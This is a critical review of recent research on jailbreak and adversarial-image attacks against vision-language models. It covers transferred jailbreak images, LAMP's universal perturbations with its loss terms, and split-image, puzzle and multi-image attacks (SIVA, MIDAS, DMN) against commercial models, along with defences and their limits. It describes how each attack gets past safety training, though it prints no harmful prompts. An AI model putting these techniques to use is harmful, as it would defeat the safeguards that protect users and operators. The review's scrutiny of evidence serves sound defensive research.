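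Li, Guo and colleagues also developed an attack called HADES, which succeeded 71.60% of the time on Gemini Pro Vision. HADES moves the harmful words from the request into the image and adds a generated harmful picture. On open models it also includes an image optimised with gradients, but they left this out on Gemini because they didn't have its weights. HADES therefore had a higher success rate without adversarial pixels than MLAI had in any of its nine results on commercial models. HADES also reworded the requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures.

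On the other models in the table, a blank or unrelated image made little difference. Some of the contrast may come from the judges. Chen and colleagues' judge scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, and they counted only scores of at least 0.5 out of 1. But Gemini Pro Vision and GPT-4V responded very differently to a blank image even with the same judge and requests, so a baseline from one commercial model can't replace a missing baseline for another.

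The topic of the picture can matter even without optimised pixels. Chen and colleagues tested pictures made of twelve tiles, some of which showed scenes generated to match the request. When they replaced those scenes with ones generated for other requests, the success rate fell by 12 points on Qwen3-VL-8B but did not change significantly on the other four models. MLAI also starts from a picture that matches the topic, so it could benefit from this effect on some services even if its pixel changes did nothing there.

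Even with the controls added, a test of this size would reveal only large effects. Chen and colleagues estimate that their comparisons can detect differences of about 6 to 10 points with 313 requests under each condition. The detectable difference is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so 60 requests could reveal a difference of about 14 to 23 points, and 20 requests one of about 24 to 40.

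### What the test supports, and later evidence

In the commercial test, the whole MLAI procedure often drew answers that the judge counted as harmful. The lowest of the nine rates was almost 40%. A company running one of these services would have reason to worry, whichever part of the procedure was responsible. But the test can't show that the optimised pixels transferred from MiniGPT-4, or that several images worked better than one on the commercial models.

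Hao and colleagues don't report testing the MiniGPT-4 images on LLaVA-2, which would have been a cleaner test of transfer. They already had a plain-text rate and a white-box MLAI rate for that model, and they could have run any further controls themselves. Jailbreak images have rarely transferred between open models that aren't closely related, so it would be unsafe to assume that the MiniGPT-4 images did.

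The commercial test appears to have no published replication. The closest later evidence comes from *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, which includes an attack with visual adversarial examples. Under that attack, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 100% of requests, Gemini 1.5 Flash 99.5%, Qwen2-VL-72B 96.5%, and GLM-4V-Plus (a Zhipu AI model) 92.5%. The Qwen and GLM models don't resist all jailbreaks this well, since they refused only 7% and 2.5% of requests, respectively, under Visual Roleplay.

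Extra tries could explain only part of the difference from MLAI's results. Even if every answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a success, the success rate would be 7.5% on GLM-4V-Plus and 0.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. At those rates, it would take about nine independent tries to match MLAI's 49% on ChatGLM and more than a hundred to match its 44% on Gemini. The requests, pictures, judges and model versions may also have contributed.

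Chen and colleagues tested newer open models from the same three developers, but they left out gradient-optimised images because those attacks need more access to a model than an ordinary user has. Their results therefore don't show whether MLAI would still work on current models.

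## LAMP: altering some of the images in one prompt

Alvi Md Ishmam and three colleagues at Virginia Tech published *LAMP* at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. Whereas MLAI's images most likely reach the model one at a time, LAMP's share a prompt, and the attacker controls only some of them. For example, a dishonest advertiser could place a picture on a web page, where a VLM later reads it together with the page's other pictures. The advertiser wouldn't know how many other pictures there were, what order the model received them in or what the user asked.

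The attack is meant to cause wrong answers, not a jailbreak. The attacker can't prepare for a particular prompt, so they use universal perturbations, which are fixed pixel patterns that they compute once and can add to any image. Ishmam and colleagues computed theirs on one open model and tested them on seven. They report an average success rate of 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best older attacks. They also argue that the altered images disturb how the model reads the unaltered ones, an effect they call "contagious". Their results are good evidence that the patterns cause wrong answers, but only weak evidence of contagion.

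Earlier attacks had already mixed altered and unaltered images. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes AnyDoor, an attack that makes the model produce a fixed phrase whenever the question contains a trigger word. For video, they added one universal pattern to randomly chosen frames, and showed examples but gave no success rate. Wang and colleagues (2025) put adversarial images and texts into the prompt as worked examples for the model to follow. According to Ishmam and colleagues, no earlier attack had learned universal patterns for only some of the images in a prompt.

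### The five terms of the loss

Ishmam and colleagues learned their patterns on Mantis-CLIP, which belongs to a family of open VLMs trained to answer questions about several images (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024, *Mantis*). Ishmam's team added patterns to only some of the images in each training prompt. They kept the model fixed and adjusted the patterns to lower a weighted sum of five terms.

Three of the terms would also make sense for a single image. The first is the average of −log(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. This term is very large when P is close to 1, so lowering it pushes the model away from the correct token. The second term measures how similar the hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the language model passes to the next, are with and without the patterns. The optimisation reduces this similarity.

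The third term does the same for the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. It uses a version of the Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance. To compute this distance, one matches every member of each set to the nearest member of the other set, then keeps one of the largest gaps. A big change in a few places therefore counts even if the weights are similar overall, whereas an average would dilute it.

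### Drawing attention to the altered images

The fourth term is the "contagious" one. Mantis-CLIP represents each image as 576 tokens. In every layer, each token divides a total attention of 1 among itself and the tokens before it. Let A_ij be the share that token i gives to token j, let N be the tokens of the altered images, and let C be all the other tokens, both image and text. The term is

L_contagious = −Σ_{i∈C} Σ_{j∈N} A_ij

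averaged over the layers and over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer. Lowering it makes the unaltered tokens attend more to the altered images.

If the tokens of an ordinary photograph attend to those of an altered advertisement, the alteration partly affects the photograph's representation too. The model may then base its answer on this distorted representation, even though the photograph's pixels are unchanged.

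The order of the images limits this effect, because an altered image placed last can't change the tokens of earlier images, though it can still influence a question that follows it. The set C includes the words of the question, so the optimisation can also lower the term by making those words attend to the altered images, without affecting the other images.

To test the term, Ishmam and colleagues learned patterns with it alone and added them to the first two images of a prompt. The unaltered tokens then attended more to those two images, as intended. They report no success rate for these patterns, so the test doesn't show that the shift in attention causes wrong answers.

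### Loosening the tie between an image and its number

Prompts with several images often number them. In the Mantis format, the word "image" and a number come before each picture. The picture's tokens can attend back to the number, which helps the model link a phrase like "image 2" in a question to the right picture.

This numbering creates a problem for the attacker. A pattern learned on the first image of each prompt may come to depend on the nearby "1" and stop working when the picture appears third. The fifth term adds up the attention that the tokens of each altered image give to their own number:

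L_number = Σ_k Σ_{i∈I_k} A_{i,n_k}

Here I_k is the set of tokens for altered image k, and n_k is the token for its number. The sum is again averaged over layers and heads. Lowering the sum makes the pattern depend less on the image's number, so the pattern should still work when the image is in a different position. It may also confuse the model about which image the question refers to, which could cause wrong answers by itself.

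Adding this term to the other four raised the success rate on Mantis-CLIP by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In an example from Ishmam and colleagues, the model had to choose the more developed of two places and picked the wrong picture in both orders. They don't report what it answered without the patterns, so it might have made the same mistake anyway.

### Success rates on seven open models

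The patterns come from 17,000 training examples and change each pixel value by at most 12/255. The test questions come from five benchmarks. In NLVR2, the model judges whether a statement about two pictures is correct, and in Q-Bench it compares the quality of two pictures. Mantis-Eval tests reasoning across pictures, and BLINK tests basic visual perception. MVBench contains questions about videos, and Jiang and colleagues used eight frames from each video.

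On Mantis-CLIP, LAMP's success rate averages 71.9% over the five benchmarks. On the other six models it ranges from 71.9% to 79.9%. This is odd, because attacks are usually weaker on models they weren't optimised on. The other models may simply make more mistakes even without an attack. The table compares LAMP's success rates with the error rates without an attack, calculated from the accuracies in *Mantis*. *Mantis* doesn't include accuracies for the seventh model, Qwen-2.5.

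| Model | Average error with no attack | Average success rate of LAMP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis-CLIP (used to learn the patterns) | 39.6% | 71.9% | 32.3 |
| Mantis-SIGLIP | 37.3% | 71.9% | 34.6 |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 35.5% | 72.4% | 36.9 |
| VILA-1.5 | 47.6% | 76.2% | 28.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 52.1% | 78.9% | 26.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.6% | 79.9% | 23.3 |

If every wrong answer counts as a success, the attack raised the error rate by 23 to 37 points. By this count, Qwen-VL-Chat has the highest success rate but the smallest increase in errors. The two sets of figures come from different experiments, and the set-ups may differ. Jiang and colleagues gave LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat all the pictures side by side as one image, while Ishmam and colleagues don't describe how they gave those two models several images.

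Their results for older attacks contain at least one apparent copying error. On Mantis-CLIP, the figures for Jailbreak-MLLM, an attack based on the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, exactly match those for another attack, UAP-VLP, on all five benchmarks. Jailbreak-MLLM also has identical figures for VILA-1.5 and LLaVA-v1.6. Jailbreak-MLLM isn't the best older attack in any of these tests, so the repetition probably doesn't affect the 56.3% average.

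### Whether earlier mistakes count as successes

The subtraction in the table is valid only if Ishmam and colleagues included in their success rate the questions that the model already got wrong without an attack. They define the rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that deceive the model into incorrect outputs, and they don't mention excluding those questions. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), one of three papers they cite for the metric, defines it just as loosely.

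Two details suggest that they excluded those questions. First, some older attacks have success rates below the model's ordinary error rate. Doubly-UAP, for example, scores 50% on BLINK with Qwen-VL-Chat, which gets 69% of BLINK questions wrong with no attack. If every wrong answer counted, the attack would have made the model much better at the task. Second, the Q-Bench figure for LAMP on Mantis-CLIP is 71.42%, but Q-Bench has 1,000 questions, so a percentage of the whole benchmark should have at most one decimal place. Counting fewer questions would explain the second decimal place, but so would averaging several runs.

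If Ishmam and colleagues excluded questions that were already answered wrongly, the attack overturned 75.8% of correct answers. But LLaVA-v1.6 answers 59% of NLVR2 questions correctly, while guessing gives 49%, so many of its correct answers may be lucky. Almost any disturbance could overturn a lucky answer. Ishmam and colleagues report no control using random noise within the same budget, which would have shown how often that happens.

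LAMP beats the best of the older attacks, which had the same budget, by 15 to 23 points on every model. This is good evidence that its patterns do more than disturb the image at random. However, the comparison is fair only if the older patterns covered as many images in each prompt as LAMP's did, and the paper doesn't report how many they covered.

### Comparison with guessing

Guessing is a useful baseline under either definition. A model that guesses gets about the same share of questions wrong whether you count all questions or only those it answered correctly before.

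| Benchmark | Images per question | Errors of Mantis-CLIP with no attack | Errors by guessing | LAMP on Mantis-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | 2 | 15.3% | 51.1% | 52.7% |
| Q-Bench | 2 | 34.0% | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Mantis-Eval | 2.5 on average | 44.2% | 77.0% | 73.4% |
| BLINK | 1.9 on average | 52.9% | 61.9% | 84.5% |
| MVBench | 8 | 51.7% | 72.7% | 77.7% |

NLVR2 questions have two possible answers, so LAMP's 52.73% is about what random guessing would produce. The model normally gets 85% of these questions right, so the damage is serious. But the attacker has destroyed the model's ability to answer without gaining control over which answer it gives. The results on Mantis-Eval and MVBench are also within about five points of guessing.

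On BLINK, the success rate is 23 points above the guessing level. The patterns may steer the model towards wrong options, but replies that name no valid option could also raise the rate. The LAMP paper doesn't explain how it treats such replies. Some models also do worse than guessing without any attack. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenFlamingo, an older open model, got only 36% of NLVR2 questions right.

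### How many images the attacker alters, and where they stand

Ishmam and colleagues varied the number of altered images with Mantis-CLIP on Mantis-Eval. The attack's success rate rose substantially from one altered image to two and changed little with further images. They take this as a sign of contagion, since two altered images seem to be enough to affect the rest.

The benchmark itself could produce the same curve. Mantis-Eval averages 2.5 images per question, with at least two in each, so no more than half of its questions can have a third image. The others have only two images, so there is nothing left to alter after the second. MVBench, which has eight frames per question, would have been a better test for a plateau.

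Altering the first two images worked best, altering the last two worked slightly less well, and altering the first and last worked least well, so the fifth term didn't make the attack fully independent of position. The ranking also fits poorly with contagion between images. If contagion were the main cause, altering the last two images should give the weakest result, because no unaltered image comes after them. When the first and last images are altered, the ones in between can attend to the first. Training may explain part of the ranking, because the examples in the paper put the patterns on the first two images.

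### How much contagion contributes

To measure the spread, Ishmam and colleagues define a contamination index:

CI = (1/(|C|·|N|)) · Σ_{i∈C} Σ_{j∈N} A_ij · d(h_i, h_j)

Here h_i and h_j are the hidden states of an unaltered and an altered token, and d is the cosine distance between them, which runs from 0 to 2. On Mantis-Eval, adding the contagious term to the loss raised the index from 0.14 to 0.31 and the attack success rate from 61.1% to 73.4%.

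The index should rise even if nothing spreads, because it is partly calculated from the attention that the contagious term directly increases. The distance is also a doubtful measure of infection, because an unaltered token that absorbed the content of an altered one might become more like it, which would lower the index. A more direct measure would compare the hidden states of an unaltered image with and without an altered image earlier in the prompt.

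The reported values don't fit the printed formula either. Each unaltered token's attention to the altered images sums to at most 1, so the index can't exceed 2/|N|. With one altered image of 576 tokens the limit is about 0.0035, and with two it is half that. The reported values are at least 40 times larger, so the calculation must have used a different scale, perhaps a sum over layers and heads.

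The gain of 12 points in success rate also disagrees with the paper's ablation table, which reports results with parts of the loss removed. With only the contagious term removed, the attack scores 70.32% on Mantis-Eval, about three points below the full attack. With both of the terms designed for several images removed, it scores 68.66%, still well above 61.1%. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. Mantis-Eval has only 217 questions, so three points amount to about seven questions. But the contagious term makes a similar difference of 3.4 points on NLVR2, which has almost 7,000 questions, so that difference is unlikely to be chance.

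A gain of about three points could come from the question's words attending more to the altered images, without any effect spreading between images. Results from the other benchmarks point that way. On Mantis-CLIP, adding the contagious term to the first three terms raised the success rate by 6.1 points on NLVR2 and 6.5 on Q-Bench, but by 4.9 on MVBench. Ishmam and colleagues found that altering two images worked best, and they appear to have done so for their main results. If they did, NLVR2 and Q-Bench had no unaltered images for the effect to spread to, while MVBench had six, yet the gain was smaller on MVBench. But their description of the attack requires at least one unaltered image, so they may have altered only one on NLVR2 and Q-Bench.

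LAMP also works on questions about a single image. With Mantis-CLIP, it succeeded 73% of the time on MM-Vet and 68% on LLaVA-Bench, about 23 points above the best older attack on each. Its lead on Mantis-Eval in the same comparison was 21 points, so most of its advantage over older attacks doesn't seem to depend on having several images. Its 70.32% success rate there equals the ablation result without the contagious term, so these runs may have left that term out.

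A cleaner experiment would be to place an altered picture before an unaltered one in the prompt and ask the model about the unaltered one. If the answers got worse, the experimenter could stop the unaltered picture's tokens from attending to the altered picture's tokens and see whether the answers recovered. Without such a test, attention across images remains a plausible mechanism, but the LAMP results don't establish it.

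### Two defences against a different kind of attack

Ishmam and colleagues tested LAMP against two defences on Mantis-Eval with Mantis-CLIP. Its success rate fell from 73.43% to 70.23% with the first and 69.21% with the second. Both defences target attackers who send a model many slightly different images and learn from its answers. These small drops are unsurprising because LAMP's patterns are finished before the target model receives any image.

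The first defence comes from Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. It adds slight random noise to every incoming image, which makes the answers to nearly identical images harder to compare. The defender has to keep the noise small because more noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Noise can also weaken a universal pattern directly, though by how much depends on the images. When Lu and colleagues added noise to images carrying an AnyDoor pattern, the pattern's success rate fell from 95.5% to 45.5% on computer-generated pictures, but only from 89.5% to 74% on photographs.

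The second defence, *Blacklight* (2020), fingerprints each incoming image and looks for streams of very similar ones. An attacker who places one altered advertisement on a page doesn't need to send such a stream.

The paper also reports success rates of 56.33% and 20.21% for an older attack under the two defences. The main text attributes these figures to Pandora's Box, but the appendix attributes them to X-Transfer. Pandora's Box is more likely, because it scored 57.58% without a defence. X-Transfer scored 52.82% without one, so the noise would have had to raise its success rate to 56.33%.

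### Open-weight targets only

Ishmam and colleagues call LAMP a black-box attack because they didn't use the other target models' weights to compute the patterns, but all seven targets are open-weight models. The paper reports no tests on GPT, Gemini, Claude or any other closed service, so it provides no evidence about whether LAMP works on commercial models. The advertising scenario is also untested. The benchmark questions are about the images in the prompt, whereas someone reading a web page may ask about something unrelated to the advertisement, and the site may resize or compress the image before the model receives it.

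Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, come closer to that setting with a single altered image, rather than an interaction between several. They propose embedding adversarial images in websites to stop AI agents from working reliably there. They optimise each image on a few open models to make the next word as uncertain as possible, so that the answers become incoherent or confidently wrong. They report that the effect transfers to GPT-5.1, a closed model.

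## Harmful content divided among several images

Three studies from the first half of 2026 report that split-content attacks, in which no single image reveals the harmful request, often succeed on commercial models. Rashid and Dasu (2026) cut one picture into pieces, an attack they call SIVA (*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*). Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) hide parts of the request in visual puzzles (*MIDAS*). Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) spread the request's words over many images and add supporting pictures, written details and a distracting task (*DMN*).

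MIDAS and DMN also change the text around the images, so their main reported success rates don't isolate the effect of dividing the content. Of the three, SIVA best isolates that effect because it keeps the text fixed.

### The gap between general training and safety training

Developers first train a VLM to understand images and follow instructions, often with several images in a prompt, and then train it to refuse harmful requests. Rashid and Dasu propose that the refusal training covers mostly single, whole images, so the model learns to combine pieces but not to refuse the harmful content they form. Xu and colleagues start from the same assumption. Liu and colleagues place more emphasis on the length of the model's reasoning, because the harmful meaning appears late in the answer, when they think safety checks are less effective.

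Rashid and Dasu tested the idea on the open model Llama-4-Scout with 500 harmful requests. Each prompt had three image pieces of equal size, and only the placement of the harmful content varied. They scored the model's tendency to refuse as

P = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the average log-probabilities per token of a fixed refusal and a fixed compliant reply. The score was about 83% with the harmful content in one piece and 44% with it spread over all three. When asked what the images showed together, the model still identified the content more than 90% of the time, so it hadn't simply lost sight of it.

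In the fully spread case, no piece scored above 14% alone. If the model judged each piece separately and refused when any one of them triggered a refusal, it would refuse at most 1 − 0.86³, or 36%, of the time. The measured refusal rate was only a little higher, at 44%. This comparison is rough because it treats the scores as independent probabilities, but the result is consistent with refusal depending mostly on the separate pieces.

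The experiment doesn't establish why. A model might be less likely to refuse when the evidence is spread across several images, regardless of its safety training, and nobody outside OpenAI or Google can check what their models' safety training contained. In the recognition test, the model was also told to consider the images together. A model can assign a high probability to a fixed compliant reply even when it hasn't yet combined the images.

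### Cutting one picture into pieces

The simplest form of SIVA sends the pieces of a picture in their original order, with the same question that is used for the whole picture. Rashid and Dasu tried it on two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two open models. Their largest sample was 1,000 requests from JailbreakV, a benchmark of generated pictures in which the harmful part is often a caption. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the image, the question and the answer.

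| Input (JailbreakV) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 8.8% | 13.6% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| Two equal pieces | 21.0% | 28.7% | 30.2% | 41.8% |
| Three equal pieces | 41.9% | 45.6% | 50.5% | 62.9% |
| Four equal pieces | 31.5% | 38.3% | 7.7% | 4.3% |

The same pattern appeared with real photographs. In a set of 75 pictures of forbidden objects, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers for 7 when the pictures were whole and 28 when they were cut into three pieces. The 95% confidence intervals, about 5% to 18% and 27% to 49%, don't overlap.

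With two pieces, the position of the cut affected the rate. On the photographs, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 28% for equal halves to 19% when one piece was three times as wide as the other and so showed most of the object. On JailbreakV, the rate rose from 21% to 33% because the off-centre cut tended to break up the caption. Putting three pieces in the wrong order reduced the rate on Llama-4-Scout from 63% to 3%. The pieces therefore need to look harmless separately, but the model must still be able to reassemble them. When given four pieces, the open models often produced nonsense answers, while the commercial models handled them better.

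### MIDAS and DMN on commercial models

Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 81.46% on four commercial models across three sets of requests: 249 from HADES, 50 from AdvBench and a reduced version of MM-SafetyBench. GPT-5-nano scored each answer from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher counted as a success. Success rates ranged from 61% to 80% for GPT-4o, from 64% to 82% for GPT-5-Chat, and from 85% to 99% for two Gemini 2.5 models. The three models they class as open had rates between 59% and 99%.

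Xu and colleagues tested ten models, mostly commercial, on three benchmarks of 500, 750 and 1,680 requests. On the 500 requests from SafeBench, with GPT-4 as the judge, DMN succeeded 89.32% of the time on average, including 83.2% on GPT-5, 94.2% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 95.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages with two other judges were 83.80% and 87.90%, so the high rate doesn't depend on lenient scoring by GPT-4.

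But GPT-4 judged whether each answer was unsafe by looking only at the answer, not at the original request. DMN's prompts already contain detailed written material about the harmful activity, so an answer that mostly restates this material could count as a success while telling the attacker little new. Xu and colleagues checked a small subset of the answers by hand and found them detailed and harmful, but they didn't measure how much of the detail was new.

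### One image compared with several

Extra images have almost no effect by themselves. Xu and colleagues added blank images to plain-text requests until the prompts were as long as DMN's, about nineteen images on average, and the success rate rose only from 7.32% to 7.68%. Repeating the image in FigStep, an older single-image attack, up to twenty times also left its success rate at about 20%.

Dividing the content does have an effect, although its size varies a good deal:

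| Comparison | Undivided or one image | Divided or several images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIVA, GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 41.9% | 33 |
| SIVA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 45.6% | 32 |
| MIDAS, GPT-4o | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| DMN, instruction only, ten models | 34.56% | 48.44% | 14 |
| DMN, with supporting material | 74.82% | 79.40% | 5 |
| DMN, full attack | 81.52% | 89.32% | 8 |

In the last two rows, both sides of the comparison include the supporting pictures, and the only difference is whether the words of the instruction are in one image or divided among several. For the comparison in the third row from the bottom, Xu and colleagues give 48.44% for the divided instruction, but elsewhere they give 51.58% for what appears to be the same condition. The higher figure would make the gain 17 points.

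The MIDAS comparison is less certain. Liu and colleagues say in the text that it used HADES, but the table's caption has AdvBench. The full attack's 80% matches GPT-4o's result on AdvBench, not its 61% on HADES, so the caption is probably right, which would make the sample about 50 requests. With two separate samples of that size, a 30-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 48 points.

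Another version of MIDAS used several images but left the harmful words intact. It succeeded 70% of the time, and a 10-point difference could be due to chance in a sample this small. Without the puzzles, the rate fell to 22%. Solving puzzles may therefore matter more to MIDAS's success than dividing the words. Adding images didn't reliably help either. With three hidden words, success peaked at six images.

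### What the accompanying text contributes

MIDAS's text gives the model a role and presses it to comply. Removing this role text lowered the rate on GPT-4o from 80% to 59%, a drop comparable to that from using only one image.

The effect of DMN's text is harder to separate from the effect of its images. Adding the supporting material raised the success rate from about 50% to 79%, but that material includes both pictures and written details, and Xu and colleagues don't test the writing without the pictures. The distracting task added another 10 points, but it has nothing to do with hiding the request, so that gain isn't evidence of whether safety training misses harmful content when it is divided up.

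The wording seems to matter even for the instruction. FigStep and the undivided version of DMN's instruction both put the request in a single image, and the images are similar in design. On the same requests and models, FigStep succeeded 20% of the time and DMN's version 35%. The accompanying text is the most likely cause of this 14-point gap, which is as large as the gain from dividing the words.

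Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, measured such influences separately. They combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing the text, five kinds of meaningful picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, as text or as writing in an image. Sixteen open and proprietary models produced 261,120 answers. GPT-5 judged them, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts. GPT-5 was also one of the tested models, and attacks on it succeeded least often (2.17%), so a different judge would be useful for that result.

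Averaged over the models, requests framed as fiction succeeded 64% of the time, while those that assigned the model a system role succeeded 23% of the time. Images had a smaller effect. A meaningful image raised the success rate by 8 to 13 points compared with no image, and the largest increase came from images of an authorisation document. Blank, noisy or unrelated nature images added at most 2.2 points. Instructions written in an image succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 51% for the same instructions given as text, and misreading explained only a small part of the difference.

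These results make it doubtful that DMN or MIDAS owes most of its success to putting words in images, and they suggest that a change of wording could account for tens of points. But Wang and colleagues didn't vary the number of images or divide a request among them, so their benchmark can't explain SIVA's gain of about 30 points with unchanged text. Their framings also didn't work well on GPT-5. The best reached 8.8%, compared with DMN's 83%, so DMN evidently adds something on that model, though the different requests and judges prevent an exact comparison. The most useful missing test would be to send the full DMN or MIDAS text with the request stated openly and no images.

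### Why these attacks work without a surrogate model

MIDAS, DMN and the simple form of SIVA use no gradients. Their images contain words, puzzles or parts of pictures that any capable VLM can read, and the attacks rely on the closed model reading them correctly. Their success is therefore not evidence that optimised jailbreak images transfer, and it doesn't conflict with the transfer failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found.

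This also means better image understanding can help the attacker. When SIVA split a picture into four pieces, GPT-5.2 and Gemini still gave harmful answers to about a third of requests, because they could reconstruct the picture while the two open models couldn't.

Rashid and Dasu optimise pixels in two later versions of SIVA. In the white-box version, they alter several harmless-looking pictures, by at most 16/255 per pixel value, so that the vectors leaving the connector resemble those of the harmful pieces. On JailbreakV, this succeeded 47.7% of the time against Qwen3-VL and 60.5% against Llama-4-Scout, close to the rates for the pieces themselves. An older attack that optimises a single image reached 28.2% and 33.5%. The starting pictures were edited versions of the harmful ones, with a toy in place of a weapon, for example. The main comparison doesn't include results for these pictures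 before optimisation, so some of the success could come from what they already show.

The optimised images lost much of their effect when sent to a different model. To improve transfer, Rashid and Dasu trained the surrogate to imitate the target before optimising the images, using the target's answers to 500 images. This raised the success rate by 35 to 43 percentage points in nearly all pairings of surrogate and target, including those with commercial targets. Images optimised on the adjusted Qwen3-VL had a 55.7% success rate on Llama-4-Scout. The training also raised the single-image attack's success rate, by up to 24 points.

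This is evidence of real transfer of optimised pixels, but it needs replication. The training images came from the same kinds of data as the test images, which may have made the imitation easier. Rashid and Dasu report more than 80% cosine similarity between the two models' image vectors after training. This is surprising because the training used only the target's text answers, which don't directly reveal how the target arranges its vectors. Gupta and colleagues compared open VLMs after the connector and found no similar pair.

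### Merging the images, filtering the prompt and retraining the model

If the danger comes from dividing a picture, a service can reassemble the pieces before the model sees them. Rashid and Dasu first tried a program that looks for matching edges and merges only images that seem to belong together. With this program, the simple attack succeeded about as often as it did with the whole picture. The program did not merge the images in the optimised versions of the attack, because those are complete pictures. Rashid and Dasu then merged every set of images and passed the result to a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision.

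| Llama-4-Scout | Simple SIVA | Transfer SIVA | Accuracy on harmless multi-image tasks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.9% | 55.7% | 79.7% | 0.84% |
| Merge everything, then classify | 17.2% | 6.4% | 33.1% | 8.8% |
| Retraining | 44.5% | 45.0% | 76.8% | 1.4% |

Merging all the images stops most of the attacks, but it ruins performance on tasks such as finding the differences between two pictures, so few services that advertise multi-image prompts could accept it.

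The retraining follows from the hypothesis about safety training. Rashid and Dasu took 1,000 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and trained the model to prefer the same answer whether the image was whole or in pieces. This needs no new human ratings. Attack success also fell by about 15 points when images were cut in ways the training hadn't included. The main results don't include the obvious control, which is to train on the same 1,000 examples with whole images only. If that lowered the success rates as much, extra safety training of any kind would explain the improvement.

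Xu and colleagues instead told GPT-5 to screen each prompt by judging all its images and text together. This filter cut DMN's average success rate from 89.32% to 28.86%, while four existing defences left it at 65% or higher. The filter also blocked 5 of 200 ordinary multi-image prompts. Xu and colleagues tested it only against DMN, the attack they had built it for, so its effect on MIDAS or SIVA is unknown.

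Liu and colleagues found that a filter modelled on Llama Guard classified MIDAS's inputs as safe, and that two other defences made the attack less successful but didn't stop it. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as it reassembles the request, but they don't test this.

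## Jailbreak images that did not transfer between open models

Split-content attacks can work without a surrogate model, but an attacker has to optimise the pixels of a jailbreak image against particular models. Open models are best for measuring how well such images transfer, because the experimenter can choose exactly how the surrogate and the target differ. In July 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open VLMs and reported what was then the main negative result on transfer.

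The researchers had reasons to expect that their images would transfer. Adversarial images were already known to transfer between image classifiers, and an earlier team had found text jailbreaks that transferred from open language models to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

### One image for every request

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that combines several vision encoders with several language models under one training procedure. The team built 18 more by joining six language models to three choices of encoder. Researchers can use this collection to vary either the language model or the encoder while keeping the other the same.

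Schaeffer and colleagues wanted universal images, each of which would make the model comply with any harmful request. MLAI has an easier task, since it uses separate images for each topic. They optimised each image to make a set of harmful answers more probable, then tested it on held-out requests. They tried three sets of requests and answers, the largest with 48,000 pairs for optimisation and 12,000 for testing. They started from random noise or an ordinary photograph, and they mention no perturbation budget.

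Claude 3 Opus rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the team rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. A score of 87.5% is an average rating of 4.5, and 40% is an average of 2.6. These scores aren't attack success rates, because a score of 50% could mean that half the answers were fully harmful and the rest safe, or that every answer was halfway between safe and harmful. The team also tried two safety classifiers, but dropped them because their ratings often differed from the researchers' judgments.

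The team compared each optimised image with the same image before optimisation, a control missing from the commercial test of MLAI.

### Success on the attacked models only

The team attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its target model in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, even when the language model had been through safety training. None of the images transferred to another model, even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model. Changing the starting picture or the set of requests made no difference.

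Strong safeguards in the target models can't explain why the images failed to transfer. None of the Prismatic models had any safety training after the connector was added, and the models in the later tests scored about 15% to 30% without an attack.

The experiment could have missed a transfer effect of a few points. Because a VLM's answers are partly random, scores for many of the models varied by about 10 points from one run to the next, even without an adversarial image. An effect anywhere near as large as the one on the attacked models would still have been obvious.

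The researchers then optimised a single image against eight VLMs at once, and repeated this with three different groups of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Optimising against eight models took about as many steps as optimising against one and reached an equally low loss. Even with eight models, the optimisation evidently found an image that suited only that group, rather than one that exploited something VLMs have in common.

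### Partial transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for conditions that should make transfer easier. They compared a Prismatic model, built from CLIP and the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, with near-copies that differed in one detail of training. All the models started with the same encoder, language model and random connector values. The attacked model scored about 87.5%.

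| How the target differed from the attacked model | Target's score with no attack | Target's score with the transferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training data (three models) | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Two-stage training instead of one-stage | – | no transfer |

If the attacked model also started near 15%, the image raised its score by about 72 points. The same image raised the scores of the models with extra training data by 25 to 45 points, or between a third and three-fifths as much.

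Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. The image worked best on versions of the model trained for 1.25 or 1.5 passes through the data, less well after two, and worst after three. The gain after three passes was about 10 points, no larger than the random variation between runs.

The two-stage result is the most puzzling. In one-stage training, the connector and the language model learn together from the start. In two-stage training, the developer first trains the connector alone, with the language model frozen, and then trains both. The connector therefore starts joint training from a different point than in one-stage training. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how the image vectors enter the language model. Two-stage training also adds training, which weakens transfer in any case.

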